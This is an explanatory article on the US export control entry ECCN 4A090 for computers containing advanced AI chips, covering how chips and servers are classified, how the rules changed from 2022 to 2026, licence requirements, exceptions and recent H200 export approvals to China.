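# ECCN 4A090: the US export control on computers containing advanced AI chips

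## What ECCN 4A090 is and why computers have their own entry

ECCN 4A090 is the entry on the United States export control list for computers that contain advanced AI chips. It also covers electronic assemblies, such as circuit boards, and other components that contain such a chip. The entry uses the performance limits in 3A090, which covers the chips themselves, rather than setting its own. A machine falls under 4A090 when a chip inside it exceeds those limits.

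A server for training AI models might hold eight AI accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of machine learning very fast, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. If the manufacturer sold the accelerators separately, each would fall under 3A090 if it was powerful enough. Once they are inside the server, the exported product is a computer, and the exporter has to look to 4A090 instead. Exporting either the server or the separate chips to China generally requires a US government licence.

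### How the control list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Each entry on the EAR's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. An exporter finds the ECCN that fits the product, and the ECCN and the destination usually determine whether the sale needs a licence. The EAR also restrict some buyers and some uses regardless of the product.

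The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* explains how the codes are built. The first digit gives one of ten categories, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter gives the type of item, with A for equipment, assemblies and components, D for software and E for technology, meaning know-how. The last three digits indicate the kind of control, and numbers from 000 to 099 stand for national security. So 4A090 denotes computer hardware with a number in the national security range.

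That number is slightly misleading, because BIS originally gave regional stability and anti-terrorism as its reasons for control under 4A090. One commenter asked BIS to renumber the new entries into the 900 series because the United States had adopted them alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) refused, because the lower numbers suited its plan to propose the items as shared controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

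"Regional stability" is one of fourteen reasons for control on the list. BIS uses it for goods such as certain thermal imaging cameras and spacecraft. Under the general test in the regulation, the eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, officials ask whether an export could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that would "alter or destabilize a region's military balance". For most entries, an exporter checks the reason for control against a table of countries. The first version of 4A090 did not use the table for its regional stability control, which applied only to China.

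### The rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that added two entries to the list, 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them (BIS, 2022). The 4A090 entry took effect on 21 October. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. Some companies complained about the speed, and BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

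BIS's reasons were mainly military. China was developing exascale supercomputers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and had announced plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to BIS, China was using such systems to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS said China was also using them for calculations in designing and testing nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles. BIS also objected on human rights grounds to the Chinese authorities' use of AI to monitor and track citizens.

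The rule gives more specific evidence about supercomputing than about AI. BIS pointed to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors and boards to produce the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers. The US government believed that both machines had a role in nuclear explosive activities. The case is directly relevant to an entry for computers because the American parts included boards as well as bare processors. BIS described the military uses of AI in more general terms. A year later, it explained more directly that developers can use advanced chips to train AI models that can improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance tools. That argument depends on a chip's speed being a guide to the AI that someone can build with it.

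One commenter disputed the military case for the control, citing research showing that China's military systems rely mostly on older, less sophisticated chips made in China, which US controls would barely affect. BIS replied that some Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but the most advanced weapons do, and so do the supercomputers that help design them. By that reasoning, the control is aimed more at the weapons China is developing than at those it already has in service.

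The 2022 BIS rule controlled both products and their uses. One part restricted many kinds of item when the exporter knew they were going into a supercomputer in China. 4A090 controls the computer itself, so it applies even if the buyer's purpose is purely civilian. BIS justified this by citing what it calls military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of joining civilian research and industry to the defence sector. Under that policy, BIS argued, neither exporters nor the US government can easily tell which sales will stay civilian.

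At first, the licence requirement for regional stability covered only China. The anti-terrorism control, which was not specific to AI computers, added Iran, Syria and North Korea. Applications for China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials started from the position that they would refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an exception for certain chipmaking items going to factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, but not for computers. It expected the new requirements for advanced computing items to add about 1,600 licence applications a year. BIS has since changed both the destinations and the review policy, most recently in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

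### One chip is enough

As BIS first worded it, 4A090.a applied to a computer, assembly or component containing chips, "any of which exceeds the limit in 3A090.a". One chip above the limit therefore puts the whole computer in the entry, regardless of the chips' total or average performance or how much of the machine's work that chip does. A workstation with one such chip has the same classification as a server with eight. A machine whose chips are all below the limit is outside 4A090, however fast it is as a whole.

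3A090 applied to chips that scored the threshold figure "or more", while 4A090 applied to computers containing a chip that "exceeds" the limit. Under a literal reading, a chip exactly at the threshold needed a licence on its own but not inside a computer. BIS probably didn't intend this gap, because it wrote "meets or exceeds" elsewhere in the same rule.

Controlling only the chips would not be enough because of how the EAR normally treat parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 770*, which interprets the control list, gives the example of ball bearings. A bearing built into a machine before shipment "loses its identity as a bearing", and the export rules then apply to the machine. Similarly, the licence or other permission for a complete machine generally also covers the normal parts inside it.

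On that basis, accelerators installed in a server would no longer need a chip licence, and a licence would be required only if the server itself needed one. If it did not, a Chinese buyer who could not order eight accelerators could order a server containing eight, then use the server or remove the chips. The chip control would then mostly have changed the form in which the chips were exported.

BIS already had entries for fast computers, including 4A003, which uses a score called Adjusted Peak Performance to measure the combined performance of a machine's processors. BIS explained that 4A090 instead depends on the performance of a single chip. At a lower level of control, BIS has one computer entry based on Adjusted Peak Performance and another based on chip performance. It said the first covers computers with processors of 64 bits or more and the second covers those with processors of lower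 bit rates. Much AI arithmetic uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the older score was a poor fit for machines built around AI chips.

### The "see-through" objection

When BIS asked for comments on the 2022 rule, one commenter objected that 4A090 was a "see-through" rule. The phrase comes from the State Department's controls on military goods, under which a controlled part can stay controlled inside a larger product, so officials in effect look through the product to the part. The commenter thought this far too broad for a civilian product that happens to include even one 3A090 chip. It asked BIS to exclude computers and assemblies with a single such chip, unless someone had put it there to evade a licence.

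The commenter cited the provision on parts in Part 770 for support, but that support is weaker than it first appears. The provision says that a part inside a finished machine does not need a separate licence because the machine's own licence covers it. It does not prevent BIS from classifying the machine by what is inside. Part 770 also gives an example in which a component changes a computer's classification. An ordinary computer may need no licence, and a motion control board may not fall under the machine-tool entry, but a computer with the board added may count as a controlled unit for running machine tools.

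BIS rejected the request. It said it needed the structure of 4A090 to stop people from getting round the chip control by building chips into larger products. It also denied that this was a see-through rule, because the computer has its own classification under 4A090 and the chip changes the computer's technical characteristics. Finally, it said the method was not new, because exporters already have to look at the processor inside a computer to work out its Adjusted Peak Performance under an older entry.

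BIS has the stronger argument on classification, because the exporter of a server applies for a licence for a computer, and the law has an entry that describes that computer. But the commenter objected mainly to the control's breadth, and relabelling the machine does not narrow the control. A civilian workstation with one chip over the limit needs a licence for export to China because of that chip, whether officials describe it as a 4A090 computer or as a box containing a 3A090 chip.

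The older entry is also less comparable to 4A090 than BIS suggested. Adjusted Peak Performance is calculated from the processors but gives a figure for the whole machine, while 4A090 has no whole-machine figure. The claim that the chip changes the character of the computer is convincing for the server, which people buy for its eight accelerators, but less convincing for a machine in which one fast chip does a minor job. In reply to a question about controlled know-how, BIS acknowledged that bringing a computer up to the 3A090 level may take no more than "inserting a card in a slot".

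The argument about evasion is much stronger and is enough to justify the rule on its own. If BIS had exempted machines with one chip, a buyer who wanted eight accelerators could have ordered eight machines. The commenter's proviso about evasion would not have helped much, because customs officers would have had to prove why a manufacturer put a chip in a computer, and nearly every manufacturer has an ordinary commercial reason. A test that depends only on the chip is crude, but it is hard to evade in this way.

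BIS offered some relief to makers of civilian products in its answers to other questions. It told a commenter who had asked about appliances that 4A090 applies only to general-purpose computers. BIS does not put network security appliances or DNA sequencing appliances in the computer category, and exporters should classify such products without regard to whether they contain a 3A090 chip. Routers and switches are also outside 4A090. A laboratory instrument with one advanced chip may therefore fall outside the entry, which addresses much of the complaint about civilian goods. The single-chip workstation is still covered because it is a general-purpose computer, so its maker has to look for relief in the licensing rules.

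## How to tell whether a computer falls under 4A090

The exporter first works out whether any chip in the machine reaches the limits in 3A090, which involves most of the arithmetic, and then whether the machine belongs in 4A090 or in another entry with a matching .z paragraph. A supplier can often give the chip's ECCN, and the exporter can check it against the manufacturer's data sheet.

### The chip test of 2022

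A chip had to meet two conditions to fall under the first version of 3A090. One was that its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to reach 4,800. A chip doing 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers reached that figure, and so did a chip doing 300 TOPS on 16-bit numbers. Chips often run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable.

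The other condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. This was the total across all its connections in both directions.

The transfer rate matters because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips have to pass results to each other constantly. But chipmakers could easily avoid the condition by slowing the links to below 600 GB/s, without reducing the chip's computing speed, and then sell the chip without a 3A090 licence. Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of its A100 accelerator for the Chinese market.

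Commenters also found problems with the arithmetic condition. They told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. Another commenter pointed out that programmable chips have no inherent ability to calculate or communicate, so their makers had to work out a theoretical figure. BIS considered compiling a practitioner's guide but decided, after consulting its technical advisory committee, that a simpler formula would be better.

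### The chip test since 2023

The revised entry took effect on 17 November 2023. It replaced the old score with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it runs a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The speed on a data sheet, in TOPS or teraflops, therefore usually includes the doubling, so the exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length.

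The technical notes to 3A090 settle most of the remaining questions:

- The bit length is that of the longer number going into the multiplication. The length of the running total does not matter.
- If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP.
- If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores together.
- If a chip handles both sparse and dense matrices, the exporter uses the dense figure. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed, which can be double the dense one.

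The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die in the chip that has non-planar transistors, the raised type used in advanced processes. It excludes the stacks of memory beside the processor.

A chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it fits any row of this table:

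| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Die size can decide how a chip is classified. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, which puts it in 3A090.a. With a die of 500 square millimetres, its density is 4 and it falls under 3A090.b. With a die of 800 square millimetres, its density is 2.5 and it falls outside both paragraphs.

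BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one controlled chip with several smaller ones that together matched its performance. Suppose a manufacturer divides a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 1,600, far below the main limit, but all three remain in 3A090.a because performance and area have both fallen by two-thirds, leaving the density of each at 6.

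The new test has no transfer-rate condition, so slowing a chip's links no longer removes it from the entry. The 2023 rule is confusing on this point because BIS told a commenter who asked for a definition of the transfer rate that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. The entry contains no such parameter, and exporters have to follow the entry.

### Chips for games and workstations

3A090 excludes a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Without this exclusion, the density limits would cover many graphics chips for home computers, which can be fast for their size. An excluded chip does not bring a computer into 4A090.

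The exclusion applies only below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, does about 660 TOPS on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 5,280. A desktop computer with that card therefore reaches the 4A090.a limit, even though it is not a data-centre server. Its intended market matters only when the exporter looks for a license exception.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) creates a presumption that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a. The presumption applies to the companies that make and package these chips, which may not know what a customer's design can do. It does not replace the performance test for a company exporting a finished server.

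### The machine

4A090 covers only general-purpose computers and their parts, so the exporter next has to decide whether the product is one of these. To decide this, the Bureau of Industry and Security has exporters disregard the advanced chip and any encryption. If the product would still belong in Category 4, 4A090 probably applies.

The method works well for clear cases. A machine that only sequences DNA is an instrument, and a rack server that runs whatever software its owner installs is a computer. The method is less helpful for a product in between, such as a medical imaging system built around an ordinary workstation. Under a note in 4A003, the older entry for fast computers, a computer can take the classification of the equipment around it if it is essential to that equipment but not its principal element. The 4A090 entry has no such note, so a manufacturer with a borderline product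 would do well to ask BIS for a formal classification.

Parts of a computer can also fall under 4A090. An electronic assembly is a set of connected components replaceable as a unit, such as an accelerator card or a board carrying eight accelerators. If it contains a chip that meets or exceeds the 3A090 limits, it can fall under 4A090 even when shipped without the rest of the server. A server shipped without the chip falls outside 4A090 on the wording of the entry, but accelerators shipped later need their own classification. One commenter asked BIS to confirm that a circuit board specially designed for an appliance would not count as an electronic assembly. BIS responded about appliances but did not mention the board.

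A computer falls under 4A090.a if any chip in it meets or exceeds the limits in 3A090.a, the matching paragraph of the chip entry, and under 4A090.b if any chip meets or exceeds those in 3A090.b. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), BIS had "inadvertently reserved" 4A090.b, leaving it blank in the 2023 rule. From November 2023 until 4 April 2024, a chip in 3A090.b was therefore on the list by itself, but 4A090 had no paragraph for a computer containing it. The 2024 wording, "meets or exceeds", also covers a chip exactly at the threshold, which the old wording missed. Under a technical note, "computers" includes digital, analog and hybrid machines.

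### Machines that belong in another entry

Many servers with advanced chips also fit an older entry. The 2022 rule dealt with them through a general phrase covering any other item on the list that met the 3A090 or 4A090 limits. Exporters had to remember that phrase while reading an entry that did not contain it. In 2023 BIS replaced it with .z paragraphs in nine entries. Seven of the nine cover physical goods:

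| Paragraph | What the entry covers |
|---|---|
| 3A001.z | Certain electronic components |
| 4A003.z | Computers with high combined processor performance, and related equipment |
| 4A004.z | Systolic array, neural and optical computers |
| 4A005.z | Systems for creating, controlling or delivering intrusion software |
| 5A002.z and 5A992.z | Products with encryption; 5A992 includes mass-market products |
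| 5A004.z | Equipment for defeating or bypassing information security |

The remaining two, 5D002.z and 5D992.z, cover software.

Encryption is the most common reason for a server to fall under a .z paragraph of another ECCN, because Category 5 includes general-purpose computing equipment that encrypts data. A server that would otherwise be classified under plain 5A992 falls under 5A992.z if one of its chips reaches the limits in 3A090. A "neural computer" in 4A004 is a device whose hardware imitates neurons, so a server does not qualify just because it runs neural networks.

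The 2023 rule removed some older controls, including national security controls, from .z items and left them under the narrower regional stability control. A fast computer in 4A003 needed a license for every country except Canada on national security grounds. Adding a 3A090 chip would have moved it to 4A003.z and ended that requirement for many destinations, making the more powerful machine easier to export. The Bureau of Industry and Security restored the older controls in April 2024. It was also concerned that an exporter might insert a chip just to qualify for a license exception open to .z items.

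A computer below all these limits may still fall under 4A994.l, which covers computers containing a chip that reaches the much lower limits in 3A991.p. Those limits start at 8 TOPS, which almost any modern AI accelerator exceeds. *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the control list, lists anti-terrorism as the only reason for control under 4A994, so the entry restricts far fewer sales than 4A090.

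### The wording after 19 November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 amends part 774 of the EAR, which contains the control list. It also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which expanded the controls on 4A090.a and the corresponding .z items but was never enforced by BIS. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the main changes, which concern remote access through data centres, additional destinations and the presumption for chip factories. None of these changes revises the performance limits or the one-chip test. The new data-centre control still identifies the relevant goods by 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z paragraphs.

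It leaves out 3A090.c, a later paragraph for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside AI processors. The two paragraphs of 4A090 also omit it, referring only to 3A090.a and 3A090.b, so this memory alone does not bring a computer under 4A090.

Exporters should take the exact paragraph number from the current part 774 rather than from an older guide, because the .z paragraphs have gained further subdivisions since 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), for example, refers to items in "5A002.z.1.a". Following an executive order, the Bureau also now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence".

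### Three servers

Each of the following servers holds eight Nvidia accelerators of one type. The speeds are Nvidia's published figures for dense matrices of 8-bit numbers. The densities are based on die areas of 814 square millimetres for the H100 and H20 and 826 for the A800.

| Chip in the server | Speed (TOPS) | TPP per chip | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | Test since 2023 |
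|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Inside | Inside |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Outside | Inside |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Outside | Outside |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for 3A090.a, so the server reaches the 4A090.a limit. It may still belong in 4A003.z. The limit in that entry is 70 weighted teraflops of Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts 64-bit arithmetic across the whole machine. Each H100 does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so the server's eight come to about 82 weighted teraflops even with the lower of the formula's two weights, 0.3.

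The A800 server was outside 4A090 in 2022 because its chip's links to other accelerators were too slow. The chip's arithmetic score was 4,992, just above the limit, but those links ran at 400 GB/s. Adding 64 GB/s for the chip's standard connection to the rest of the computer brought the total to 464 GB/s, well below the 600 GB/s limit. The 2023 test does not count link speed, so the same server now reaches the 4A090.a limit. The chip also meets the density limit, though either would be enough.

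The H20 has fast links but much less computing power. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 needed for the first band of 3A090.b, and its performance density is below the 3.2 needed for the second. The server therefore falls outside 4A090 and is classified under 4A994.l, or under an encryption entry without the .z. The US government later required licences for the H20 through a separate action, which did not change this classification.

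### Common errors

4A090 has no limit for the machine as a whole, so the exporter adds up the processing units within each chip but does not add the chips together. The eight chips in an H20 server have a TPP of 2,368 each. Their total of 18,944 is more than the TPP of a single H100, but it does not determine whether the server falls under 4A090. Other parts of the EAR do use totals, such as Adjusted Peak Performance. The data-centre control that Morrison Foerster describes starts above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000.

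Sparse figures lead to wrong classifications mainly for chips near the limits. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 teraflops at 8 bits, with a note that this assumes sparsity. An exporter who overlooks the note gets double the correct TPP, but the H100 is far above the limit either way. The same mistake would give the H20 a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 5.8, wrongly putting its server in 4A090.b.

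Some exporters also stop at the first ECCN that fits. A company that has always sold its servers as 5A992 encryption products may keep using that code after fitting H100s, and miss the .z paragraph with its additional licence requirement. Another company may classify a server under 4A090 because it contains H100s, without checking other ECCNs. If the server also exceeds the 4A003 limit, the company misses a national security control that applies to every destination except Canada.

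## How to tell whether a shipment needs a licence

The exporter of a 4A090 computer has to check where the computer is going, who ultimately owns the recipient and what the recipient will use it for. Any of these can create a licence requirement. The exporter then looks for a licence exception and, if none applies, sends BIS an application. Several of these rules changed on 19 November 2026, so older guidance can be wrong.

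### Where the machine is going

An exporter needs a licence to send a 4A090 computer to any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which are BIS's lists of destinations of concern. D:1 covers national security concerns. D:4 covers missile technology concerns and includes Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for export control purposes includes Hong Kong.

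Since 19 November 2026, the exporter has also needed a licence to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that machines may end up somewhere else. This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

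These requirements also cover reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country. A server built abroad can also need a licence, because the EAR apply to many foreign products made with US technology. A server that fits 4A003 is also subject to that entry's national security control.

In 2023 BIS extended the control, which originally covered only China, to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those it also lists as close partners, such as Israel.

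The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring a licence worldwide for 4A090.a, the matching chips and the related .z items (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Computers in the lower band, 4A090.b, stayed under the 2023 rule. New licence exceptions eased the requirement for 18 allies and partners and for small amounts of computing power. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

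The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Anyone reading them then would have concluded that a large order of H100 servers for Poland needed a licence, but in practice BIS did not ask for one. The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide requirement. For most of the world, this only brought the text into line with practice, but Singapore and Malaysia now face a stricter rule than any BIS had enforced on them before.

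### Who ultimately owns the recipient

A company needs a licence to receive a 4A090 machine anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The table shows how the destination and ownership rules apply to the same machine, assuming no other control applies.

| Recipient | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No | Neither the country nor the owner is on a list |
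| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | The parent is in a D:5 country |
| Thai company in Thailand | Yes | Thailand is one of the five added countries |
| Thai subsidiary of a US company | No, if the exporter files reports | The US-headquarters exclusion applies |
| Chinese subsidiary of a US company, in China | Yes | The exclusion covers only the five added countries |

The ownership rule dates from November 2023 and remained in effect after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). Many companies had been unsure whether it still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it from § 744.23 of the EAR to § 742.6. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to settle the matter.

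Under the guidance, "bona fide operators of data centers" did not have to stop using or servicing machines already in place until BIS gave further notice (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS did not define a bona fide operator, so companies that had received unlicensed machines were unsure whether they had this protection.

### What the recipient will use it for

The November 2026 rule added a control on data centres that rent out computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a machine will go into a data centre, in any country, that gives companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned). "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by ignoring obvious signs.

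Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a server with eight has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. Access to 94 such servers gives a total of 11,905,664, just below the threshold, and a 95th brings the total to 12,032,320, just above it. Counted as single chips, it takes 758 H100s to reach the threshold.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 50 H100 servers at each of two sites. If the sites are linked, their combined total of about 12.7 million exceeds the threshold. If they are separate, each site's total of about 6.3 million is below it.

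This control still applies to shipments covered by the US-headquarters exclusion. An exporter could ship H100 servers to an American cloud company in Malaysia without a licence for the destination, but it would still need a licence if it knew that the company was going to rent 95 of them to a Chinese AI developer.

The control also applies when the use changes later. If a data centre buys its servers for local customers and then starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. A reexporter who knows of the planned use also cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign products with a small share of US content from the EAR. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

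Commercial recommender systems are exempt. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or posts to show, and BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". In the rule, the 90 days apply to these data centres, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described them as time for companies with pending chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

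### The dispute over remote access

The new control narrows a long-held BIS position. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy H100 servers could therefore rent them in another country, and the data centre did not need a licence to provide access.

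The government argues that renting chips gives a company much the same capability as owning them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that help develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage and disinformation campaigns. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments, and credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

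Industry comments are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises affected companies, has already identified likely objections to the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. It suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which could be expensive for a business that saves money by pooling its machines. It also calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "significant but contestable".

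BIS's argument about purpose is convincing, because a model trained on 95 rented servers is as capable as one trained on 95 servers that the developer owns. Its legal argument, that the control is a "logical extension" of existing ones, is weaker, because BIS had told data centres in its own opinions that selling computing power was outside the EAR. Some data centres will have signed long contracts on that basis, and they now have 90 days to get a licence that they may not receive. The comment period closes about a month before that deadline, which leaves BIS little time to change the terms.

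### License exceptions

An exporter who needs a licence under the destination or ownership rules may be able to use a license exception instead. Three matter most for 4A090 machines:

- **Notified Advanced Computing (NAC)** covers less sensitive machines going to Macau, D:5 countries or companies with headquarters there. The exporter notifies BIS 25 days before the shipment, and BIS can refuse.
- **Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)** covers the same kinds of machine going to D:1 and D:4 countries that are not also in D:5. The exporter does not have to notify BIS first.
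- **Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)** covers items sent abroad for development, production or storage, except to countries under an arms embargo.

Licence exceptions NAC and ACA do not cover computers that reach the 3A090.a limits through chips designed or marketed for data centres. An H100 server therefore does not qualify, but a desktop computer with a GeForce RTX 4090 can, because Nvidia sells that card for games. Servers in the lower band, 4A090.b, can also qualify. The two exceptions are the main relief for makers of civilian workstations, but a workstation does not qualify if its one advanced chip is a data-centre accelerator.

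BIS created the licence exception NAC in 2023 and split off ACA in April 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule added three more licence exceptions, ACM, AIA and LPP. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes AIA, which allowed exports to the 18 allies and partners, and LPP, which allowed limited amounts of computing power to go to most countries.

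ACM remains in effect after the November 2026 rule. AIA and LPP have little purpose without the worldwide licence requirement. NAC and ACA are older than the Diffusion Rule, so its rescission does not by itself end them. But the Diffusion Rule had amended both, so an exporter should check their conditions in the current § 740.8 before relying on either.

### How BIS reviews an application

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts from a presumption of denial for most 4A090 machines going to D:5 countries or Macau, as it did for China in 2022. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has made an exception for China and Macau since 15 January 2026. Officials now decide those applications case by case when the TPP is below 21,000 and the total memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its working memory) is below 6,500 GB/s.

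Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000. BIS named the H200 and MI325X as examples, and it appears to have set the limits to fit them.

The limits make sense for a server only if the exporter applies them to each chip. Eight H200s have an aggregate TPP of 126,656, so a limit of 21,000 for the whole machine would exclude every eight-H200 server. The wording also supports this reading, because BIS uses the definition of TPP from 3A090 and measures bandwidth between a single chip and its memory.

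The applicant also has to meet several conditions:

- The exports must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- The aggregate TPP of the product sent to China and Macau must not exceed half the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.
- The machines must not be for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no prohibited party may have remote access to them.
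- The recipient must screen its customers and describe its physical security. The applicant must list any intended cloud users from eight destinations, including China, Russia and Iran.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before export.

Applicants must therefore calculate aggregate TPP as well as the TPP of each chip. An order for 100 eight-chip H200 servers adds 12,665,600 to the total for China and Macau. If Nvidia had sold one million H200s in the United States, it could send up to half that number, 500,000, to China and Macau. A company cannot design a special version just under the 21,000 limit and sell it only in China, because none could be sent there without US sales.

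BIS justified the new policy by citing the national security benefits of US leadership in AI, and presented the conditions as a way to protect American supply and keep China's computing capacity below that of the United States. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), President Trump had said he would allow H200 sales after meeting President Xi in 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months.

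The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Reexports from other countries and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China and Macau still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company can therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 server for Shanghai than for Frankfurt. A Taiwanese company makes the H200, so the chips must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff.

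### Approvals and deliveries

BIS has approved far more chips than Chinese companies have received. Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2026 show licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had asked to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 were for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some of the approved buyers to the list only after BIS had granted their licences.

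The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, so some came before the January policy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The entries in the committee's records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the total counts chips that BIS was willing to allow, not chips that arrived.

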